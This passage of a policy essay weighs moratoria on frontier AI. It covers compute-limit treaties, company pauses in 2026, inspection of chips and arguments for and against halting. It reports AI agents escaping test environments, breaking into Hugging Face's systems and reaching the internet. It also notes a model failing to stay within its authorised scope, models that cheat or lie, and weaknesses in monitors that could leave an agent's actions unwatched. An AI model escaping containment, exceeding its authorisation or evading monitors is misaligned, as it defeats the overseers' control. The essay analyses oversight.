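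This would not affect existing AI products, which may help explain why people as different as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, could sign it. But the statement does not specify which training runs count as developing superintelligence, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Proposals for a moratorium on heritable genome editing have the same gap.

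MIRI's researchers filled in many of these details a month later in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty limits training by the amount of computing used, which inspectors can estimate in advance. States would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twenty times the upper limit to train GPT-4.

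To make the limit enforceable, states would also keep track of AI chips. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so someone with 16 of them in a basement would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 62,500,000 seconds,

or about two years at full speed, to reach the prohibited level. Real training runs rarely get even half of the theoretical speed, so four or five years is more realistic. A person with only a few hidden chips would therefore not be much of a threat, and inspectors could concentrate on larger collections.

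A limit on computing gradually becomes less effective if researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so the draft prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. This ban is much harder to enforce, because a new algorithm can start on a whiteboard. MIRI's researchers admit that progress in AI methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

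### Calls from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

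Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted a way to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not promise to slow down now.

OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company and said it expected that the world would need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future" (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Amodei thought that point had already come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In its full form, AI would design and build each new generation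 without people.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees, so that they could check training methods as well as finished models. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Competition law, for example, can treat an agreement between rivals to hold back products as a cartel. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The main difficulty would be verifying that everyone complied.

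Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI promised to match it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier".

Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. His closest proposal to a termination condition is a system of checkpoints, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. A model that reached a defined level of ability could not advance further or go on sale until its developer had evidence that it had particular safety properties. Slow and fast developers would thus face the same test but wait for different lengths of time. However, somebody would have to define the levels and decide whether the evidence was good enough.

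### A promise to pause, withdrawn

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with the dangers of its models. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

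The new condition depends on how far behind Anthropic's rivals are, as well as on its own models and safeguards, which the old condition already covered. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Unless a few months counts as a significant lead, the company has released itself from the duty to pause in the circumstances it usually faces. It can still choose to pause, and by the end of the year it had voluntarily delayed some of its work.

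### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Most of the halts in 2026 followed incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of the closed environments where companies were testing or training them. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September another OpenAI model reached the internet.

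OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then examined each type of work and decided whether it could safely resume. Some work restarted fairly soon under new controls.

A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules call "Critical". For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

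Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, which let OpenAI look for dangerous behaviour before training anything larger. Much of the work on Astra waited until engineers could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, the company began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra.

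OpenAI kept some of the controls it had introduced. Automated monitors now watch its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools. If they flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

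The second pause began on 20 September. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, but set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems and look for ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after eleven days. It did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

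Unlike the bird flu pause of 2012, this one changed the case for resuming. OpenAI says that between 20 September and 1 October it found and repaired faults it had not known about. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's claim that agents found no internet route that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity".

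But OpenAI designed the test, interpreted the results and decided when to restart. On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported new weaknesses they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

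After the pause ended, OpenAI continued to train frontier models without access to the live internet, giving them a stored copy of parts of the web for practice instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", though the company did not describe those safeguards. The restriction is itself a moratorium, with a narrow scope and a vague condition for ending it.

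The two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total, about a seventh of the six months that the signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for. They covered only part of one company's research.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market.

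On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards. OpenAI set no release date for it. The company requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Internal committees may review the decision to advance a model, but OpenAI does not need outside approval.

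Holding back a release protects the public only if the model does not escape while the company is still training or testing it. The Hugging Face break-in involved models that were not on sale, so pausing training mattered too.

### Anthropic's partial pauses

Anthropic first halted some of its work in the summer. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By then it had disclosed incidents involving its own models.

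The company announced larger measures on 30 November. It delayed pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one.

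Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also started running its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access, to make the models harder to steal.

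The delay was still in force in early December. Anthropic plans to judge its own progress in January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied. The release pause is harder to assess because its effect depends partly on what the company counts as a new frontier model. Scripps News points out that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to its best ones.

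Amodei considers six weeks substantial, given how close the leading companies are. He puts the usual gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of it if every American company waited equally long. By itself, Anthropic's delay mainly gives its American rivals a chance to catch up or move ahead. A delay that costs the company money is at least some evidence that Amodei is serious, though commentators have suggested that the call for pacing was a way to promote the company before it sold shares.

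### Two weeks between generations

Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During this time, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The wait is meant to give people time to study each new model before it is used to help build the next one.

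This is a small moratorium that restarts with each generation. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would make something similar compulsory for all frontier companies. The laws would require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible authority could extend.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the voluntary version to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations would separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from AI of extreme ability. The waiting periods would then add at most

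6 × 14 = 84 days.

The legal version would add 360 to 540 days. Both figures assume that a company would otherwise put each new model to work immediately. If it would have spent the first two weeks testing the model anyway, a 14-day wait would have almost no downside or benefit.

Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a small first step, and says that Anthropic may lengthen the period. Even a short wait could establish the practice, so that a regulator would later only have to change its length. But two weeks may be too short to discover much. Researchers who found a serious problem on the thirteenth day would need the power to extend the wait, and under the voluntary version Anthropic makes that decision.

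Amodei has also proposed that companies be required to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, not just before they sell it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk were unacceptable, or if a model's safeguards were too weak for its abilities. They could therefore impose a moratorium on a single model for as long as the problem lasted. But Amodei rejects a general halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

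### Who can check

Without outside evaluators, nobody could tell whether a company was keeping its own waiting period. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The following month, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A regulator would need that kind of information to set a speed limit, and the public would otherwise have depended on the company for it.

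Evaluators' access is narrower than Amodei first described. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which supports the idea, reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has let evaluators see everything an employee can, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Thezvi also expects that a company acting in bad faith could satisfy a legal duty to report risks without revealing much. Evaluators working on site are harder to deceive, but only if they can choose what to inspect.

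### How governments responded

The American government has refused to slow AI down. After Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected the proposal because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. At the end of the month, he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

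On 29 September, however, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It does not suspend any activity or set a condition under which a company would have to stop. Amodei welcomed it, but two months later he called for compulsory tests and for regulators who could block a model.

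Chinese reactions to the September essay were hostile. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping said it followed a "Cold War playbook". The state-run Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from setting the rules. Amodei had given some grounds for this suspicion, because he wants to combine cooperation on safety with continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. China therefore has reason to ask whether a slowdown is meant to preserve its rival's lead.

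The United States and China have nevertheless begun to talk. After Xi visited Washington in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could help prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack and give officials a place to discuss limits on training, but neither country has to slow its AI development to use it.

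## Which lessons hold for transformative AI?

If the United States and China agree to slow AI down, they will be holding back a technology that is already making people rich, which none of the moratoria that lasted for decades had to do. Maas noted on Verfassungsblog that AI lacks many of the features that helped countries abandon other technologies or agree to ban them. The table compares AI at the end of 2026 with the conditions behind lasting restraint.

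| What helped restraint last elsewhere | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Weak profit or need | No. Anthropic alone is worth about $1.3 trillion |
| Few capable actors | Partly. A few companies in two countries lead, but others are months or years behind |
| A shared stigma | Hardly. People who fear superintelligence still use AI products |
| Substitutes | Partly. Existing models and specialised systems could stay in use |
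| Rules that make the halt hard to lift | Not yet, because there is no general halt |
| Visible violations | Yes for large data centres, no for research on algorithms |
| Payment to a country that holds out | Possible, for example through access to computing |

AI may also have great military value. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) expects autonomous weapons to give a far greater advantage than chemical weapons, which countries agreed to ban. She predicts that governments will race for general AI much as they raced for the atomic bomb.

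Another difference is that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that it falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer in late 2026 could match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, with about a sixtieth of the computing, well below the draft treaty's limit.

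AI systems also help to build their successors, and METR estimates that this nearly doubles the pace of that work at Anthropic. If officials took three years to write new rules, as they did after the 2014 pause on virus research, the models those rules were written for would no longer be in use.

In one respect, AI is easier to restrain than biology. Many laboratories can grow bacteria, but training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Few companies can make these chips, and the data centres that hold them use enough electricity for outsiders to notice.

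### Say in advance what would end it

The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA named two findings that could end its moratorium and asked for a meeting to review it. People who want a halt to heritable genome editing have instead set an end date and kept moving it. An end date for an AI moratorium is easy to set but hard to justify, because nobody knows how long the safety research will take.

Scher and colleagues would instead wait for findings. They might require years of success in solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They might also require agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They leave the exact terms open and expect that meeting them could take decades.

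It would be hard to judge whether these conditions had been met. A method that works on today's models may fail on a much more capable one, and nobody can test it on a superintelligence without building one. A moratorium therefore needs a named body to weigh incomplete evidence, a deadline for its report, and a rule for what happens if it can't decide.

Without such a rule, a short delay could last indefinitely, because each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may decide that it is still too soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

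### Use the time to learn

The recombinant DNA moratorium and OpenAI's pause in September 2026 produced safeguards that changed the case for resuming, but the bird flu pause mostly did not.

For AI, however, much of the learning may require the systems that a moratorium would prevent. Belrose argues that alignment researchers made little progress before 2020 because they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They wrote theories that didn't fit later models. She fears that a pause would bring those conditions back.

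Her history is a good argument against stopping in 2015, but researchers now have very capable models that they don't understand. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick leading models into breaking their rules, and that the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie despite their developers' efforts. Researchers could spend a long pause working on these problems without training anything larger. They would need access to the best existing models, though, so a moratorium that shut those models down would waste much of the pause.

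### Keep safety research outside the scope

The 1974 moratorium left biologists free to develop weakened bacteria. In AI, safety research is harder to separate from the research a moratorium would stop. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them polite and harmless, but it also made them far more useful. Belrose concludes that alignment and capability are almost inseparable.

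An exemption for anything called safety research would therefore invite abuse, as Japan's scientific whaling permits did. But requiring approval for every safety project would delay the work the moratorium is supposed to make time for. A better rule would exempt specific activities. Anyone could examine, attack or monitor an existing model, while a training run above the limit would remain suspended whatever its purpose. This would delay some good safety experiments, but inspectors wouldn't need to guess at researchers' motives.

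### Don't let insiders judge the risk alone

Capron objected at Asilomar that weighing the risks was a decision for society. His objection applies even more strongly to AI companies, which have a more obvious conflict of interest. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* contrasts the academic biologists of the 1970s with AI developers, most of whom work for competing private companies. Biologists at Asilomar agreed to share safer strains freely, whereas OpenAI gave competition as one reason for withholding details of how it trained GPT-4.

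Yet AI insiders know things that outsiders can't easily find out, and many of them are worried, as the employees' statement of July 2026 showed. Excluding them would be foolish. It would be sensible for the companies to supply the evidence, outside evaluators to check it, and a public body to decide.

Outsiders can fail too, as the US government did with its 2014 pause on virus research. A decision by outsiders is more legitimate only if people can see the reasons for it, which is difficult when companies treat the evidence as a trade secret.

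### Act before large interests form

Scientists could give up mirror bacteria easily because no company depended on them. Companies already depend on AI in general, but nobody sells superintelligence yet, so it may not be too late to give that up. However, investors already value AI companies partly on what they expect future models to do.

Scher and colleagues add that the longer governments wait, the more chips there will be to find and the more likely it is that some state will build a secret facility. Bostrom worries instead that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would do more good. Unheeded warnings can also discredit the people who gave them if no disaster follows.

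Both can be right, because a government can prepare for a halt before imposing one. It could register chips, require companies to report large training runs and give inspectors the right to enter facilities. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and building up to their full treaty. These measures cost much less than a halt and would be useful even if a halt never came.

### Bind those who would defect

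If only careful developers halt, the least careful one decides whether the work continues. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. That is longer than any company's pause so far, but much shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues think may be necessary.

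They would therefore have the United States and China lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. Countries that joined could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions and, as a last resort, unspecified action to disrupt their AI projects. Japan's payment to Russia for a waste plant suggests that benefits can work. But Russia only had to give up a cheap way to dump waste, and a country that expects AI to make it rich and powerful would ask for far more.

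### How inspectors could check a limit on computing

To enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run, inspectors would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check what their owners use them for.

Finding the chips would be the most politically difficult of these tasks. Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence and surprise inspections. They reject a voluntary register because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Tracking only new chips wouldn't be enough either, since a large unmonitored stock of older chips would remain dangerous even if it were a small share of the world total.

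Once inspectors knew where the chips were, they would need to distinguish training from ordinary use, such as answering customers' questions. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might eventually do this, but the technology is immature, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access.

The 16 H100s that anyone could keep unregistered cost about half a million dollars in 2025. An H100 running at half its theoretical speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so someone who wanted to reach the prohibited level in 30 days would need

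10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000) ≈ 770 chips.

Hiding 770 chips is possible but much harder than hiding a flask of bacteria. Doing as much computing in one month as went into training GPT-4 would take about twenty times as many chips.

Progress in algorithms would steadily undermine these checks. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the limit on unregistered chips must fall just as fast to give the same protection:

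| Years after the treaty starts | Unregistered chips allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Less than 1 |

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Some recent models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer, which a limit on training doesn't restrict.

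This is why the draft treaty also prohibits some research. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. These checks are much weaker than counting chips. But algorithms might improve more slowly under a moratorium, because researchers could no longer test their ideas at full scale.

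### Prohibition until somebody shows it is safe

Scher and colleagues argue for prohibition mainly because a mistake could be irreversible. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, while the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. Developers create an AI system through an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably explain why the resulting system acts as it does or predict how it will act in a new situation.

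Since nobody knows how much computing power it would take to produce a dangerous system, Scher and colleagues want a limit well below the current frontier. They also want development to stop before such a system exists, because governments would then have to control every computer that could run a copy, as well as those that could train a new model.

Bostrom objects that people are already dying. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and compares it instead to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing. Suppose people now have 40 more years to live on average, and would have 1,400 if their risk of death stayed as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases their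 life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and it counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom chose this restriction deliberately, and in a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he emphasises that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. His earlier work on future generations implied that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction slightly less likely.

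In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. That reading is fair to much of the paper, but Bostrom also argues for a pause at a particular moment.

### A pause that depends on tests

When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay depends on how dangerous AI is at the start and how quickly safety work reduces the danger. In his simplest version, the best time to launch is

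t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the initial risk of catastrophe, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of dying before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best time is now. With his values for life expectancy, and safety work that cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives these delays:

| Initial risk of catastrophe | Best delay |
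|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 20% | 8 months |
| 50% | 9 years |
| 80% | 14 years |

However, safety work is unlikely to proceed at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up greatly once researchers can examine the finished system and use its help, then slow again when they have solved the easier problems. A pause of a few months once the system is finished might therefore achieve more than a pause of several years now. He recommends moving quickly towards general AI and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully.

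He would also base the length of the wait on test results. In his model, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 per cent of the time. If the risk stayed the same over three tests, such a system would pass all of them 51 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a system with a 10 per cent risk and less than 1 per cent for one with an 80 per cent risk. Tests like these can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

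A single company can pause in this way, much as OpenAI did in 2026. A leader that pauses alone creates no enforcement bureaucracy, and the pause ends naturally when a rival catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so a rival could catch up before the work is done.

Scher and colleagues' stronger objection is that the dangerous system would already exist. After the Hugging Face break-in, nobody can assume that it would stay contained until deployment. The tests would have to begin during training, and a bad result would have to stop training immediately.

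### Regulation without a halt

Regulators could instead set requirements for each model and let development continue. Biologists controlled recombinant DNA this way for decades after a moratorium of seven months. Regulation preserves useful products, can change as evidence arrives, and can start before every country agrees. The Harvard International Review article argues for "speed bumps" over a complete pause. Governments could also steer money and researchers from dangerous projects towards safer ones, such as specialised medical systems.

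This approach relies on somebody knowing which precautions work, as the scientists at Asilomar largely did. Scher and colleagues argue that no regulator knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so a licence would give false assurance. Bostrom thinks that permitting AI only when it meets safety standards might in theory be better than a ban, but he doubts that anyone could write precise enough criteria.

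The objection is serious for superintelligence but weaker for the next model, because its developers can at least test its controls and look for weaknesses. Laws like those Amodei proposes would also let regulators halt one model without halting the field. Without that power, regulation would resemble the White House accord, which is voluntary.

### The case for not slowing down

Belrose thinks steady progress is itself a safety measure. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build one, watch it fail and correct it. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, engineers can keep working this way. She also argues that AI is easier to shape than a child or a pet, because researchers can read and change everything inside it. The training process adjusts the whole system directly, so she thinks it would probably remove a secret plan to harm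 people.

Scher and colleagues answer that people can read billions of numbers without understanding them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company despite their training, which counts against her optimism. But OpenAI also discovered many weaknesses that year by watching capable agents attack its systems, which fits her argument about learning from failure.

Belrose also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a moratorium, since governments don't pause most technologies. A critic points out in reply that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe. That justifies treating AI differently, but it doesn't show that a pause would reduce the risk.

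### Would a pause backfire?

Opponents most often warn that a country that paused would lose its lead. As *Pause For Thought* puts the argument, if America stopped and China didn't, China would have caught up by the time America resumed. The companies that care most about safety would also be the most likely to comply.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, replies that this may not be a race worth winning. In her simple game, two sides choose whether to build AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other, but building may also destroy everything, which costs each side 10. If d is the chance of destruction, a side that builds alone can expect

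−1 + 10(1 − d) − 10d = 9 − 20d.

Holding back is worth zero if the rival also holds back, so building alone is worthwhile only if d is below 45 per cent. Whether to build also depends on the rival's choice and on the loss from destruction, which Grace admits should be much larger than 10.

| Cost of destruction | Build whatever the rival does | Do the same as the rival | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
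| 10 units | Risk below 45% | 45–90% | Above 90% |
| 100 units | Risk below about 8% | 8–90% | Above 90% |

With a 10 per cent risk and the higher cost, each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too, but would build otherwise. Inspections could provide that assurance. The numbers are invented, and leaders who think the risk is tiny would race anyway. But the game shows that having a rival isn't automatically a reason to go faster.

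Another objection is that hardware would keep improving during a pause, and companies would use all the stored-up progress at once when it ended. Belrose cites a trend in which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. After ten years it would be 16 times as great, and the sudden jump in ability might leave no time to correct mistakes. But over six months the increase is only

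2^(0.5/2.5) ≈ 1.15,

or about 15 per cent. Better algorithms would add more, about 70 per cent in six months at the historical rate. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause than a short one, and strongest if algorithm research continues throughout. Governments could raise the limit gradually instead of removing it overnight. Belrose doubts that real politicians would manage this carefully, and the history of moratoria gives her some reason.

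She also expects work to move elsewhere. Researchers could stay at home and train models on computers in countries that hadn't joined, and the least cautious would be the most eager to. Controlling the chip supply is a reasonable answer for the largest models, because training them takes thousands of chips, but it becomes a poor one as the computing needed falls. Grace adds that countries with very different cultures have often adopted similar restrictions without a treaty, such as those on genetically modifying people. That is encouraging, but human genetic modification never offered governments the prospect of a decisive military advantage.

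Enforcing a ban could also be dangerous. Belrose fears that a global authority strong enough to maintain a ban might become a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues respond that superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power, which would be worse. This is a good reply to someone who wants no restrictions at all, but someone who favours ordinary regulation could reasonably want to avoid both dangers. Limiting inspections to large data centres would reduce the threat to privacy, but only until a dangerous model could run on a home computer.

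### A moratorium drafted and repaired

Suppose that in January 2027 the leading American AI companies sign a one-sentence promise not to start any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, except for safety research, until scientists agree that larger models are safe. This limit is about five times the estimated computing used to train GPT-4. Earlier cases suggest how the promise's scope, actors and termination condition would each fail.

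| Part of the promise | Predicted failure | Earlier case | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs above 10²⁶ operations | Companies divide the work into smaller runs | Cloning laws that named only known methods | Count all the training a model has ever had |
| Exception for safety research | Companies relabel ordinary training | Scientific whaling permits | Exempt the study of existing models, not larger runs |
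| American companies only | Others continue | Russia's waste dumping | Include every country with a large stock of AI chips |
| No limit on preparations | Someone resumes suddenly from a strong position | Soviet nuclear tests in 1961 | Register chips and inspect large data centres |
| "Scientists agree" | Nobody can say whether they have | Heritable genome editing | Name a panel, its tests and a reporting date |
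| Companies supply the evidence | Outsiders don't trust the result | Bird flu research | Give outside evaluators access |

The repaired agreement might last twelve months. Before it started, a panel without financial ties to AI companies would publish the tests it planned to use, and it would report after nine months. If existing models passed the tests, the suspension would end. If they failed, it would continue for another six months while developers worked on the faults. If the panel produced no report, the suspension would be extended once, by six months, and then lapse unless the governments voted to renew it. The moratorium could therefore not become a ban simply because the panel was missing, as happened with fetal research when there was no ethics board.

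Renewing or ending the suspension shouldn't require a unanimous vote, because one government could then decide for everyone. Requiring a majority that includes both the United States and China would reflect who has the AI chips. Each of them would still have a veto, but neither is likely to join without one.

The panel would have to lower the limit regularly to hold models' abilities constant. After a year of normal progress in algorithms, a run of 10²⁶ operations could produce a model that previously took 3 × 10²⁶, so the panel would have to cut the limit to a third. It might instead leave the limit unchanged, since companies would more easily accept an agreement that slowed progress without stopping it.

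Ending the suspension needs as much care. During the year, a dollar would come to buy about 1.3 times as much computing, and better algorithms would make that computing about three times as effective. Together they would allow a jump of about

1.3 × 3 ≈ 4 times

for the same money, even if no company had bought extra chips in the meantime. The panel could double the limit every few months and test the new models at each step.

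Even this version could fail as the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 did, if one government decided that it needed better AI more than the agreement. That government could quickly start a prohibited training run on the chips that companies use to serve customers, leaving other countries little time to respond. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty has this weakness. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but it would also end the safe uses of AI that the treaty is meant to preserve.
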